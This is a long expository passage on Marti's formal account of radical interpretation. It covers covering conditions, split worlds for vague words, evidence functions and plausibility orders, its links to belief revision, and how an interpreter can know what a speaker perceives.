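1. By the acceptance principle, *b*(*t*) ⊆ *I*(*p*) for every *t* in *T*.
2. The union of these belief sets is therefore also included in *I*(*p*).
3. Since *T* covers *s*, *b*(*s*) is included in that union, and hence in *I*(*p*).
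4. By the acceptance principle again, she accepts *p* in *s*.

The condition is also sufficient. Let *I*(*p*) be the set of worlds that are in her belief set in at least one situation where she accepts *p*. If she accepts *p* in *s*, then *b*(*s*) is included in *I*(*p*) by construction. Conversely, if *b*(*s*) is included in *I*(*p*), then the situations where she accepts *p* cover *s*, so she accepts *p* in *s* by the covering condition.

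This is the simplest of Marti's representation results, theorems that state exactly which behaviour a kind of model can account for. It guarantees that an interpretation exists, but not that it is unique. The construction always produces the narrowest meaning that fits. If the interpreter had seen the woman accept *p* in the rain and not accept it on the beach, and knew nothing about "not *p*", the construction would produce {*w*}, although {*w*, *v*} and {*w*, *u*} would also fit.

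To judge whether real speakers meet the covering condition, Marti looks at two simpler conditions that follow from it.

*Monotonicity* means that if the subject has all the beliefs in one situation that she has in another, she also accepts all the sentences in the first that she accepts in the second. Suppose she accepts some sentence when she sees drops on the window but can't tell whether it is still raining. If she then goes outside and finds that it is raining, she has gained a belief and lost none, so she should still accept the sentence.

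*Exact covering* concerns situations that together cover every way an opinion could become more definite. The woman believes that it is not raining in all three of these situations: on the beach, at the wet window after the rain, and at the dry window. On the beach she has no view about whether there are drops on the window, while at the wet window she believes there are drops and at the dry window she believes there are none. If she accepts a sentence at both windows, the drops evidently make no difference to whether she accepts it, so she should also accept it on the beach.

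Monotonicity and exact covering together are slightly weaker than simple covering. Suppose she has the belief set {*w*, *v*} in one situation, {*w*, *u*} in another and {*v*, *u*} in a third, and she accepts *p* only in the last two. Neither condition excludes this, because no belief set here is included in another and none is the union of the others. Yet no interpretation fits, because *p* would have to be true in all three worlds, and then she would accept it in the first situation too. If the interpreter had also observed her without any opinion, with the belief set {*w*, *v*, *u*}, the two conditions would exclude the case. She would have to accept *p* there by exact covering, and then with {*w*, *v*} by monotonicity.

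Marti finds both conditions plausible. If someone appeared to violate monotonicity, he would sooner conclude that the interpreter was wrong about her beliefs than that the account was too restrictive. That seems right for sentences about rain and windows, but not for sentences like "It may be raining". A woman who sees drops on the window and is unsure whether it is raining will accept that sentence. When she looks outside and sees that the rain has stopped, she no longer accepts it, although she has kept all her earlier beliefs. "I know whether there are drops on the window" raises a similar problem for exact covering, because she would accept it at the wet window and at the dry one but not on the beach.

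These sentences depend on the speaker's own state of mind, while the worlds in the example differ only in the weather and the window. Marti sets aside beliefs about one's own beliefs and leaves words like "may" for further work. His conditions are therefore most convincing for sentences about the subject's surroundings.

### Vague sentences and split worlds

Vagueness causes a different problem. Suppose a man is standing next to the woman, and only his height matters. In world *x* he is 1.6 metres tall, in *y* 1.8 metres and in *z* 2 metres. She can see that he is 1.8 metres tall, so her belief set is {*y*}. She speaks English, and the interpreter asks her whether the man is tall. He is a borderline case, so she accepts neither "The man is tall" nor "The man is not tall".

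No interpretation function on these three worlds fits her behaviour. She should accept "The man is tall" if it is true in *y*, and its negation if it is false there. The model cannot represent her as unsure of the facts, as it could with the rain, because she knows the man's height and her belief set has no second world where the sentence could differ in truth value.

(The difficulty only arises once the interpreter has identified her word for "not". If he treated "The man is tall" as an atomic sentence, he could simply conclude from her not accepting it that it is false in *y*.)

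Larger belief sets bring similar restrictions. Suppose her belief set contains two worlds and she accepts a sentence of the form "*A* or *B* or *C*". At least one of *A*, *B* and *C* is true in each world. Picking a true one for each world gives at most two of them, so she must also accept a shorter sentence that leaves one out. It would be odd if what people could accept depended on how many worlds an interpreter had put on his list.

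Marti solves this by *splitting* worlds, which means allowing several copies of the same world. In the example, he adds a copy of *y*, called *y*′, in which the man is also 1.8 metres tall. Her belief set becomes {*y*, *y*′}, and the sentence "The man is tall" is true in one and false in the other.

| World | Height of the man | "The man is tall" | In her belief set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1.6 m | False | No |
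| *y* | 1.8 m | True | Yes |
| *y*′ | 1.8 m | False | Yes |
| *z* | 2 m | True | No |

She now accepts neither the sentence nor its negation, because neither is true in both *y* and *y*′. She still accepts "The man is tall or he is not tall", which is true in both.

Splitting doesn't change her beliefs about the man's height, so she still believes that he is 1.8 metres tall and that he is taller than 1.7 metres. A *splitting function* links every copy to the world it came from, and the same listed facts hold in both. A copy is in her belief set after the split exactly when the original world was in it before. The interpreter also still knows what every world is like, so splitting doesn't bring back the problem of the undescribed world.

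According to Marti, the same sentence about the same man, at the same height, can be true in one copy and false in the other because the copies differ in what "tall" means. The word applies to a man of 1.8 metres in *y* but not in *y*′. The woman knows how tall the man is but is unsure what "tall" means. On this reading, she accepts a sentence if and only if she believes that it expresses something true. Marti regards this as a variant of epistemicism, the view that borderline cases involve ignorance, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994).

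Some readers will feel that she isn't ignorant of anything, and that English leaves the case open. Marti offers them an alternative that keeps the original three worlds and uses more than one interpretation function. One function assigns {*y*, *z*} to "The man is tall", and another assigns {*z*}. She accepts a sentence only if she believes what it expresses on every function. With the belief set {*y*} she again accepts neither the sentence nor its negation. Marti shows that this alternative accounts for exactly the same linguistic behaviour as splitting does, at least in models where the interpreter knows all the subject's beliefs. An interpreter therefore can't tell from what she accepts whether she is uncertain about her language or the language itself is indeterminate.

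Splitting could also hide a mistake. She might accept neither sentence because they are about something the interpreter left off his list, and Marti knows of no good way to tell the two cases apart.

Once he allows splitting, Marti can again give two conditions that behaviour meets exactly when it has an interpretation, now for a language that contains "not", "and" and "or". The *conjunctive consistency condition* is that if the belief sets for several situations have a world in common, the sentences she accepts in those situations must be consistent with one another. For example, {*w*, *v*} and {*v*, *u*} share *v*. If she accepted *p* with the first belief set and "not *p*" with the second, both sentences would have to be true in *v*, which is impossible.

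The *conjunctive covering condition* extends simple covering by letting the interpreter combine situations first. Suppose she accepts *q* when her belief set is {*w*, *v*}, and "not *p*" when it is {*v*, *u*}. The only world in both sets is *v*, so when her belief set is {*v*} she must accept "not *p*", *q* and everything that follows from them logically. (Real people don't always notice what follows from what they accept, an idealisation that Marti acknowledges and keeps.)

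### How much the interpreter had to know

With this idealisation, Marti judges the account to meet the variety requirement, since he can't think of convincing behaviour that it excludes. He also thinks it meets the determinacy requirement, because the interpreter knows what each world is like and can narrow down the meanings of the subject's sentences by observing her when she has sufficiently different beliefs.

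The weak point is the belief function. When the woman was on the beach, the interpreter assumed that she had no view about the distant window, though he could hardly have learned this by looking at her. Suppose he was wrong, and she believed that the window had dried. Her belief set was then {*u*}, and her accepting "not *p*" shows only that *p* is false in *u*. Together with what she accepted in the rain, this leaves {*w*} and {*w*, *v*} as candidates for the set of worlds where *p* is true, so "Pui pui" may mean that there are raindrops on the window. The interpreter would have taken it to mean that it is raining, and nothing he observed would have revealed the mistake.

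Marti concludes that the account fails the little-input requirement because it assumes too much, namely that a radical interpreter knows all of a subject's beliefs in every situation.

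## How does an evidence function reduce this to knowledge of perceptual beliefs?

An interpreter can often tell what someone sees without knowing everything she believes. In Marti's example, a woman inside a building is looking at a window with drops of water on it. The lights are on and it is dark outside, so she can't see whether it is still raining. Anyone standing next to her can safely say she believes there are raindrops on the window. Whether she also believes it is raining depends on how she reasons, which an observer can't tell from the scene.

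The evidence function *e* assigns to each situation *s* an *evidence set* *e*(*s*), which contains the worlds compatible with all her perceptual beliefs in *s*. In the dark room she sees the drops, which rules out *u*, the world with the dry window. What she sees is compatible with both *w*, where it is raining, and *v*, where the rain has stopped but the drops remain, so her evidence set is {*w*, *v*}.

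Mathematically, an evidence function is the same kind of thing as a belief function, since both assign a set of worlds to each situation. They differ in how much the interpreter claims to know. Because the woman believes whatever she perceives, her belief set must lie within her evidence set:

> *b*(*s*) ⊆ *e*(*s*).

In the dark room this leaves three belief sets, apart from the empty one:

- {*w*}: she takes the drops as a good enough sign that it is raining;
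- {*w*, *v*}: she is undecided about the rain;
- {*v*}: she believes that the rain has stopped, perhaps because she is always optimistic about the weather until she sees otherwise.

One set can represent all her perceptual beliefs, because a belief set lies within each of several propositions exactly when it lies within their intersection. But this works only if her perceptual beliefs are consistent. If she perceived both that it was raining and that it wasn't, her evidence set would be empty, and so would her belief set.

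Marti finds a suitable notion of evidence in Lewis's *Elusive Knowledge* (1996). Roughly, a world is *uneliminated* if the subject's perceptual experience and memory in that world exactly match her actual ones. The actual world always passes this test, so the set of uneliminated worlds is never empty. Strictly, the test requires a list of worlds that specifies how things look to her in each. An interpreter with only three weather worlds has to rely on his sense of what a person would normally believe in each world. If he suspects that a demon is tampering with her experience, he should add worlds in which it does.

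The interpreter still needs a rule that leads from the evidence set to the belief set. Marti tries two.

### Fixed prior beliefs

On the simpler proposal, the woman has *prior beliefs*, which she holds independently of her evidence about the present situation. Let *U* be the set of worlds in which all of them are true. Her belief set contains the worlds that are compatible with both her prior beliefs and her evidence:

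> *b*(*s*) = *U* ∩ *e*(*s*).

Suppose her only prior belief is that if there are drops on the window, it is raining. This belief is false in *v* and true in the other two worlds, so *U* = {*w*, *u*}. In the dark room her belief set is {*w*, *u*} ∩ {*w*, *v*} = {*w*}, so she believes that it is raining.

The interpreter has to work out what *U* is, together with the meanings of her sentences, from her evidence and from what she accepts. Suppose she accepts "Pui pui" (*p* for short) in the dark room and "not *p*" on the beach, where she can see that it isn't raining but can't see the distant window, so her evidence set is {*v*, *u*}. The world *v* is in both evidence sets. If *v* were also in *U*, it would be in both belief sets, and *p* would have to be both true and false there. So *v* is not in *U*, and she must have the prior belief that drops mean rain. Both *w* and *u* must be in *U*,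 because otherwise her belief set would be empty in one of the two situations and she would accept every sentence in that situation.

Marti takes this example to suggest that the proposal does reasonably well on determinacy. It fixes the subject's prior beliefs and what *p* means at the worlds compatible with them. But the interpreter can't determine whether *p* is true in *v*, because *v* is never in her belief set and so nothing she accepts on any occasion can bear on this. The interpreter therefore can't tell whether "pui pui" means that it is raining, {*w*}, or that there are drops on the window, {*w*, *v*}.

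The proposal fails when she walks up to the window and sees that it has just stopped raining, although the drops are still there. Her evidence set is now {*v*}, so her belief set, {*w*, *u*} ∩ {*v*}, would be empty. She would then accept every sentence of her language, including both *p* and "not *p*", whereas an ordinary person would conclude that the rain had stopped.

This is Marti's own objection, and choosing different prior beliefs or a different meaning for *p* doesn't help. Suppose she accepts *p* in the dark room, but at the window accepts "not *p*" and no longer accepts *p*. Her evidence set at the window lies within her evidence set in the dark room, so whatever *U* is, her belief set at the window lies within her earlier belief set. Since *p* is true in every world of the earlier set, it is true in every world of the later one. But she accepts "not *p*" at the window, so *p* is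 also false in every world of the later set. The later set must therefore be empty, and she would then accept *p* at the window, which contradicts the supposition.

Prior beliefs can only remove worlds from the evidence set, so she can gain beliefs from new evidence but never lose any. Acceptance must then be monotonic relative to evidence, so if *e*(*s*) ⊆ *e*(*t*), she must accept in *s* every sentence she accepts in *t*. This is false of anyone who jumps to a conclusion and changes her mind after looking again, although monotonicity was plausible as a condition on all the subject's beliefs.

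For atomic sentences, attributing prior beliefs to the subject does not let the interpreter explain any more behaviour. Marti proves that a record of what the subject accepts can be interpreted with prior beliefs exactly when it can be interpreted with her evidence set as her whole belief set. Both interpretations require the simple covering condition.

Once the interpreter can recognise words for "not", "and" and "or", prior beliefs help a little. In the dark room and on the beach, the woman's evidence sets share *v*, yet she accepts *p* in one place and "not *p*" in the other. If these evidence sets were her belief sets, she would violate the conjunctive consistency condition. Prior beliefs allow the interpreter to avoid this by dropping *v*. But her behaviour must still meet the conjunctive covering condition, which implies monotonicity, so the interpreter still cannot account for the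 case at the window.

### Ranking the worlds

Marti's second proposal replaces the set of prior beliefs with a plausibility order. He writes *x* ≤ *y* if the subject considers world *x* at least as plausible as world *y* in every situation where her evidence is compatible with both. She believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that her evidence leaves open:

> *b*(*s*) = Min<sub>≤</sub>(*e*(*s*)).

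Here Min<sub>≤</sub>(*e*(*s*)) is the set of worlds in *e*(*s*) that no other world in *e*(*s*) beats, where *x* beats *y* if *x* ≤ *y* but not *y* ≤ *x*.

The order must be reflexive (every world is at least as plausible as itself) and transitive (if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*). It must also be well-founded, which means there is no infinite sequence of worlds each more plausible than the last. Otherwise, an infinite evidence set might have no most plausible worlds, and her belief set would be empty even though her evidence was consistent. The order need not compare every pair of worlds, because she may have no view about which of two is more plausible.

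Suppose the woman finds *w* more plausible than *v* and doesn't compare *u* with either. The table lists her belief sets beside those of a woman whose prior beliefs are {*w*, *u*}.

| Evidence | Evidence set | Belief set with prior beliefs | Belief set with the plausibility order |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dark room, she sees drops | {*w*, *v*} | {*w*} | {*w*} |
| At the window, she sees drops but no rain | {*v*} | empty | {*v*} |
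| On the beach, she sees no rain | {*v*, *u*} | {*u*} | {*v*, *u*} |
| She can see neither the weather nor the window | {*w*, *v*, *u*} | {*w*, *u*} | {*w*, *u*} |

In the dark room, both women infer that it is raining. At the window, the woman with the plausibility order gives up this belief and comes to believe that the rain has stopped, because the world *v*, which was less plausible than *w*, is now the only one left.

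(In his printed version of this example, Marti mixes up the labels of the worlds. The order used here is the one his description of the woman requires.)

The two women also differ in what they believe on the beach. The one with prior beliefs reasons that since it isn't raining, the distant window must be dry. The other has no opinion about the window. This difference comes from the order used in the example. If the other woman ranked *u* and *w* equally, and both above *v*, she too would believe on the beach that the window was dry.

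A plausibility order can represent any set of prior beliefs. The worlds in *U* are equally plausible and form the top level, and all other worlds form a level below. As long as the evidence leaves open some world in *U*, the belief set is *U* ∩ *e*(*s*), just as before. When the evidence rules out all of *U*, the subject falls back on the lower level and believes only what she perceives. More levels would give her more sets of beliefs to fall back on.

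The ranking stays the same in every situation, and only the evidence changes. When she changes her mind at the window, she is applying the same ranking to a smaller set of worlds.

### Telling a meaning from an inference

The interpreter now has two unknowns, the order and the interpretation function, and a single observation may fit several combinations of them. Suppose he has only seen the woman accept "Pui pui" in the dark room. The sentence might mean that it is raining, if she infers rain from drops, or that there are drops on the window. If she is the optimist, it might mean that there are drops but no rain.

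Each interpretation predicts something different about what she will accept when she can see more.

| Meaning of *p* | Her ranking of *w* and *v* | Dark room, {*w*, *v*} | Sees that the rain has stopped, {*v*} | Sees that it is raining, {*w*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | *w* more plausible | accepts *p* | does not accept *p* | accepts *p* |
| There are drops on the window | any | accepts *p* | accepts *p* | accepts *p* |
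| There are drops but it is not raining | *v* more plausible | accepts *p* | accepts *p* | does not accept *p* |

If she stops accepting *p* when she looks out and sees that the rain has stopped, the sentence can't mean that there are drops on the window, because she can still see them. If she goes on accepting it, it can't mean that it is raining. In the latter case, the interpreter can separate the remaining two meanings by observing her when she can see rain falling. (He would also have to see what she accepts when the window is dry, since *p* might be true in *u* as well.)

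The observation at the window works because her evidence set contains only one world, *v*, so her belief set is {*v*} however she ranks the worlds. In situations like this, the interpreter has full knowledge of her beliefs about the listed facts, as he did in the earlier account, but now he gets it from what she perceives.

Once the interpreter has used such situations to establish that *p* means that it is raining, he can go back to the dark room and find out how she reasons. If she accepts *p* there, she finds *w* more plausible than *v*. If she accepts "not *p*", she finds *v* more plausible. If she accepts neither, she ranks neither world above the other. Two women who speak the same language and see the same drops could accept different sentences, and the interpreter would attribute this to their different rankings.

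This procedure depends on finding situations where perception settles every fact on the list. For facts that nobody perceives directly, the interpreter has to work out the meaning and the order together. Marti says the order seems to him reasonably determinate in all the examples where the linguistic behaviour is rich enough, but he doesn't prove that the result is unique.

### Which behaviour an order can explain

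The woman has less evidence in the dark room than at the window, yet she accepts *p* only in the dark room. Monotonicity relative to evidence therefore fails, as it should. Monotonicity relative to belief is unaffected, because her belief sets in the dark room and at the window are {*w*} and {*v*} respectively, and neither is a subset of the other.

Exact covering still holds relative to evidence. If her evidence set in *s* is exactly the union of her evidence sets in a group of situations *T*, and she accepts a sentence *p* in all of them, she must accept *p* in *s*. The argument, for any plausibility order, runs as follows:

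1. Take any world *m* in her belief set for *s*. No world in *e*(*s*) is more plausible than *m*.
2. Since *e*(*s*) is the union of the evidence sets for *T*, *m* is in *e*(*t*) for some situation *t* in *T*.
3. Every world in *e*(*t*) is also in *e*(*s*), so no world in *e*(*t*) is more plausible than *m*. Hence *m* is in her belief set for *t*.
4. She accepts *p* in *t*, so *p* is true in *m*.
5. This holds for every *m* in her belief set for *s*, so she accepts *p* in *s*.

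The third step works only if the covering is exact. The dark room's evidence set {*w*, *v*} also covers the evidence set {*v*} at the window, but it contains an extra world, *w*, which beats *v*. So what she accepts in the dark room doesn't determine what she accepts at the window. Simple covering has to be dropped because it allows such extra worlds.

Marti proves that, for atomic sentences, a record of what a subject accepts has an interpretation with a plausibility order if and only if it meets the exact covering condition relative to her evidence function.

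The "if" part relies on splitting worlds into copies, the device he introduced for vague words. A different example shows what the copies do. Suppose the woman sees a wet street, and there are three worlds: one where a sprinkler wet it, one where there was drizzle and one where there was a downpour. Let *p* mean that it has rained. She accepts *p* while all three worlds are open. If she learns either that there was no downpour or that there was no drizzle, she stops accepting *p*, because the sprinkler then seems too likely to ignore.

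No order on these three worlds fits. For her to accept *p* at first, either drizzle or a downpour must rank above the sprinkler. But if drizzle does, she should still accept *p* after ruling out a downpour, and if a downpour does, she should still accept *p* after ruling out drizzle, whereas she stops accepting it in both cases. An order does fit if we split the sprinkler world into two copies, with only drizzle ranked above the first and only a downpour ranked above the second. While all three possibilities are open, each copy has a world ranked above it, so she accepts *p*. When she rules out a downpour, nothing ranks above the second copy, so she no longer accepts *p*. The same holds for the first copy when she rules out drizzle.

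With vague words, the copies differed in what a word meant. These two copies have the same facts and can have the same meanings, and differ only in their place in the ranking. It is hard to see how the woman could have a view about them. Marti reports that he could not find a good characterisation of what rankings can explain without copies, so a ranking of the worlds themselves may explain less than his theorem suggests.

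(He also allows a model to leave out some of the original worlds altogether, as if the subject had forgotten about them. If her evidence then left open only worlds she had forgotten, her belief set would be empty. He accepts this because excluding it would add a consistency condition to the theorem.)

### When the interpreter can recognise "not", "and" and "or"

If the interpreter knows which of her words work as logical connectives, he can combine what she accepts in different situations, and the condition becomes more complicated. Marti states it using two auxiliary notions. Let *X* be a set of worlds and *A* a sentence.

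A world is *potentially A* in *X* if there are situations whose evidence sets all contain that world and lie within *X*, and the sentences the subject accepts in those situations together entail *A*. If such a world were among the most plausible in *X*, it would also be among the most plausible in each of those evidence sets. Everything she accepts in those situations would then be true in it, and so would *A*.

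A world is *implausible* in *X* if this reasoning leads to a contradiction. Such a world can't be among the most plausible worlds in *X*. In the running example, *v* is implausible in {*w*, *v*} because it is in the evidence sets for both the dark room and the window, both sets lie within {*w*, *v*}, and she accepts *p* in one situation and "not *p*" in the other. The interpreter can conclude, without knowing what *p* means, that she ranks *w* as more plausible than *v*.

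The *plausibility covering condition* requires her to accept *A* in a situation *s* whenever there is a set *X* containing all of *e*(*s*) such that:

- every world in *X* that is outside *e*(*s*) is implausible in *X*; and
- every world in *e*(*s*) is potentially *A* in *X*.

Suppose that on another occasion she walks outside and sees that it is raining, so that her evidence set is {*w*}. Let *X* be {*w*, *v*}. The only world outside her evidence set is *v*, which is implausible in *X*. The world *w* is potentially *p* in *X*, because it is in the evidence set for the dark room, where she accepts *p*. The condition therefore requires her to accept *p* in the rain. This is reasonable, because in the dark room she had already concluded that *w* was the actual world, and seeing the rain confirms it. Evidence can make her give up a sentence if it surprises her, but not if she already believed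 it to be true.

Marti proves that behaviour in such a language has an interpretation with a plausibility order if and only if it meets this condition. The condition is stronger than exact covering and weaker than conjunctive covering. It still implies that the subject accepts every logical consequence of what she accepts, an idealisation carried over from the earlier account. He suggests that the condition, read loosely, is the counterpart of Davidson's principle of coherence.

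### Where the ordering technique comes from

Marti traces the idea of looking at the minimal worlds in an order to *Counterfactuals* (1973), where Lewis used it to specify when conditionals about what would have happened are true. In its simplest form, a conditional "if *A*, then *C*" is true in an order if *C* is true in all the minimal *A*-worlds. Lewis's order ranks worlds by how similar they are to the actual one, while Marti's ranks them by how plausible the subject finds them.

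The theory of belief revision studies how a rational person should change her beliefs when she learns something that may contradict them. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the theory its classic form in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), and Adam Grove's *Two Modellings for Theory Change* (1988) gave a version with ordered worlds. As Friedman and Halpern describe it in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, the new beliefs come from the most preferred worlds consistent with the new observation. If the observation is the woman's evidence set, this is the rule Marti uses.

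Computer scientists developed a similar technique for reasoning whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn in light of new information. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) defined a class of "preferential" consequence relations by a set of rules. They proved, as a representation theorem, that a relation belongs to this class exactly when some model with an ordering of this kind defines it.

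Marti's proofs use the same connection with conditionals. For each sentence the woman accepts, a conditional has to be true in her order, namely that if her evidence is true, then so is what the sentence expresses. He collects these conditionals and applies a theorem from his work with Riccardo Pinosio, which provides an order (with copies of worlds where necessary) in which the only true conditionals are those that follow from the collection by certain rules. The covering conditions guarantee that the conditional for a sentence she doesn't accept never follows, so the order never makes her accept such a sentence.

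Marti's account extends this tradition to a subject whose language the interpreter doesn't know. Theorists of belief revision usually assume that the subject speaks the theorists' language, or they describe her beliefs directly as propositions. Marti's interpreter has to find the order and the meanings at the same time. Existing results in belief revision can be seen as solving the easier case in which the interpreter already knows the meanings.

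Much of this literature also assumes that the order is *complete*, meaning that any two worlds can be compared in plausibility. Marti drops this assumption because he found no succinct conditions for complete orders. Earlier work also does without it, including Hans Rott's on belief revision and Frank Veltman's on conditionals.

### Sensible behaviour that the order excludes

Marti considers this the most balanced account in the dissertation. It requires knowing only the subject's perceptual beliefs, a requirement he calls quite modest, and he can't think of any plausible behaviour that it fails to interpret. But some reasonable ways of forming beliefs violate exact covering.

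One of them relies on probability. Suppose the woman assigns probability 1/4 to rain with drops, 1/2 to drops without rain, and 1/4 to a dry window, and accepts a sentence if she thinks it more likely than not. The sentence "It is not raining but there are raindrops on the window" is true only in *v*.

| Evidence set | Probability of *v* given her evidence | Does she accept the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
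| {*w*, *v*}, she sees drops in the dark | 2/3 | Yes |
| {*v*, *u*}, she sees that it is not raining | 2/3 | Yes |
| {*w*, *v*, *u*}, she can see neither | 1/2 | No |

The last evidence set is the union of the other two, so exact covering requires her to accept the sentence there too. She doesn't, and no plausibility order can explain her behaviour, because an order that ranks *v* above both *w* and *u* also ranks *v* highest when all three are open.

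Marti mentions this rule for acceptance as a topic for further work, and notes that someone who follows it may accept two sentences without accepting their conjunction. Exact covering also fails with a rule that avoids this problem. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, describe a model in which the agent starts with the most probable answers to a question and adds less probable ones until their total probability reaches a threshold. Equally probable answers go in together, and the agent believes that one of the answers in the resulting set is true. Because this set serves as a belief set, she also believes the conjunction of any two things she believes. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the woman believes in both of the first two situations that *v* is the actual world. With no evidence, *v* reaches only 50 per cent, so *w* and *u* both have to go in, and she has no opinion.

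Learning causes a more ordinary difficulty. If a subject has the same evidence set on two occasions, exact covering requires her to accept the same sentences on both. Suppose the woman sees drops in the dark on Monday and accepts that it is raining. On Wednesday a neighbour tells her about his new sprinkler, which sometimes hits her window. On Friday she sees drops in the dark again and no longer accepts that it is raining. Her evidence set is {*w*, *v*} on both evenings, so no single order fits both, although she has behaved sensibly.

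The interpreter can deal with this by adding worlds that differ in whether there is a sprinkler and counting what she remembers as part of her evidence. Lewis's definition of an uneliminated world already includes memory. On Friday her evidence then rules out the worlds without a sprinkler, and her ranking of the remaining worlds can leave the question of rain open. But the interpreter now has to know what she remembers as well as what she is looking at. Standing next to her, he can see the drops on the window but not what the neighbour told her on Wednesday.

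## How could an interpreter know what a subject perceives and accepts?

Before Marti's interpreter understands a word of the subject's language, he needs records of what she perceives in each situation and of which sentences she accepts there. With a healthy adult in daylight, he can usually fill in the first by looking at what is in front of her and the second by listening to her. Both steps rely on assumptions about her mind, and if these are wrong, he can assign the wrong meanings to her words.

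### What it takes to see that it is raining

When Marti's interpreter sees a woman getting wet in the rain and concludes that she believes it is raining, he assumes that she is a sensible human being. On this assumption, she can tell rain from spray or sleet, so she has something like a concept of rain. Her senses work much as the interpreter's do. She is also paying attention, since someone absorbed in a phone call may not notice a light drizzle. A critic can object that an interpreter who knows all this already knows a good deal about her mind.

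Marti points out that decision theorists make a similar assumption. When a woman puts on her rain jacket, they take it as a sign that she expects rain, but only because they assume she knows which garment she is putting on. If she has mistaken it for her pullover, her choice is no evidence that she expects rain. Marti's assumption therefore has a respectable precedent, but the comparison doesn't help the interpreter check it.

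If an interpreter is wrong about what a subject perceives, he can misinterpret her words. Suppose "Pui pui" means that it is raining, and the woman tends to infer rain from drops on the window. She looks at the window just after the rain has stopped. The interpreter sees that it has stopped and assumes that she does too, so he records the evidence set {*v*}. But she isn't wearing her glasses and can make out only the drops. Her evidence set is {*w*, *v*}, so she infers that it is raining and accepts "Pui pui". The interpreter concludes that the sentence is true in *v*. If she also accepts it in the rain, and doesn't accept it when the window is dry, he will decide that it means there are raindrops on the window, which fits all his observations.

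He would notice a problem if she wore her glasses on another such evening. She would see that the rain had stopped and would not accept "Pui pui". According to his records, she would have had the same evidence set twice but accepted the sentence only once, which the exact covering condition rules out. So he can use the theory to partly check his guesses about what she perceives. But he can't use it to work out which entry is wrong, and if she never wears her glasses, he may never discover the mistake.

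The worry about concepts is less serious for Marti than it looks, because in his models believing that it is raining just means having ruled out every listed world in which it isn't. The interpreter needn't know whether the subject thinks of rain as condensed vapour or as a gift from the gods, but he does need to know which of the listed worlds she can tell apart. If the interpreter's list distinguishes rain from sleet but she can't see the difference, her evidence set should include both rain worlds and sleet worlds whenever she is out in either.

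### Shared causes

Davidson would say that the interpreter can attribute beliefs about rain to the woman without first discovering her concept of rain. On the causal theory that Eelink describes, her belief is about rain because rain typically causes it, and triangulation identifies rain as the cause she shares with the interpreter.

But the interpreter must still tell a mistaken belief from an unfamiliar concept. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) considers a learner who says "That's a cow" when faced with a bull. She may have mistaken the bull for a cow, or she may be using "cow" correctly for a concept that covers both cows and bulls. Davidson concedes that nothing in her behaviour with that one sentence could show which is true. Asking whether she agrees with other speakers is not enough either, because she would disagree with them in both cases.

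His solution is to look at other sentences. Suppose she assents to "That's an udder" in front of cows but usually not in front of bulls. This suggests that she can see the difference between the animals and uses "cow" for both. The distinction becomes much clearer once she can explain her errors, for example by saying "That looks green" or "I thought it was an oasis".

The test relies on interpreting some of the subject's sentences. Davidson can accept this because he works out beliefs and meanings together, but it is awkward for Marti, whose interpreter needs the evidence function before interpreting any sentences. Marti sees a connection between his assumption and triangulation, but he doesn't commit to Davidson's causal mechanism. He says only that there must be some way to determine the subject's perceptual beliefs.

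Shared causes also don't show what the subject is attending to. In a 1990 passage quoted in Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* (2002), Davidson says that interpretation depends, in the simplest cases, on objects and events "salient to both speaker and interpreter". To know that the rain is salient to the woman this evening, the interpreter has to know that she has noticed it. The causal theory explains what her belief is about if she has one, but not whether she has one now.

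### Experiences before beliefs

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, proposed that the interpreter instead attribute perceptual experiences to the subject first, and only then beliefs and meanings. McGinn developed this method, which resembles Quine's, as part of an attack on Davidson's principle of charity.

Using this method, the interpreter would begin with how the window looks to the woman standing at it, given the lighting, her position and her eyesight. This would help with the missing glasses, because an optician can measure her eyesight with an instrument, without asking her anything or knowing what she believes. The interpreter could also leave open whether she has a concept of rain, since a small child might have much the same experience at the window as an adult.

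The interpreter would still have to work out how things look to the subject. Her position and her eyes determine what light reaches her retina, but he will probably imagine himself in her place to get from that to her experience. He also needs a rule for inferring her perceptual beliefs from her experience. He can't simply assume she believes things are as they look, because people often know that they aren't.

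### Lines that look unequal

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends. The fins fold back like arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Her experience represents the lines as unequal, but she doesn't believe they are.

Suppose an interpreter lists three worlds, where *x* is the actual one. In *y*, someone has redrawn the lines so that they really are unequal but look just as they do in *x*.

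| World | Length of the lines | How they look | What her ruler shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | equal | unequal | equal |
| *y* | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| *z* | equal | equal | equal |

If the interpreter treats whatever the subject's experience represents as a perceptual belief, he will attribute to her the belief that the lines are unequal, {*y*}. She also remembers measuring them and finding them equal, which gives {*x*, *z*}. These sets have no world in common, so if he counts both as evidence, her evidence set is empty, and she should accept every sentence of her language. A conflict about two lines would therefore deprive her of evidence about everything else she perceives, including whether it is raining outside.

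Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, avoids this by defining an uneliminated world as one where the subject's experience and memory are exactly as they actually are. He stresses that an experience eliminates a world because the subject doesn't have that experience there, not because what it represents is false there. Her visual experience occurs in *x* and *y* but not in *z*, so it eliminates *z*, even though the lines are equal there. Her memory of the measurement occurs in *x* and *z* but not in *y*, so it eliminates *y*. Only *x* is left, so she correctly believes that the lines are equal and look unequal.

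Before she measures the lines, her evidence set is {*x*, *y*}. If she finds *y* more plausible, she will believe the lines are unequal. On Marti's account, the mistake comes from her plausibility order, not her evidence. Evidence in Lewis's sense never rules out the actual world, so it can't by itself give her a false belief. An interpreter who uses this notion must therefore attribute a mistaken inference to her whenever an illusion deceives her, even if she isn't aware of making one.

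The interpreter's list of worlds also has to include the actual one. His usual list of three weather worlds has none with rain and a dry window. Suppose an awning shelters the window, and the woman can see both the rain and the dry glass. No world on the list matches what she sees, so her evidence set is empty, even though her eyesight is fine. Marti presupposes that the list includes the actual combination of relevant facts, so the interpreter has to add a world with rain and a dry window.

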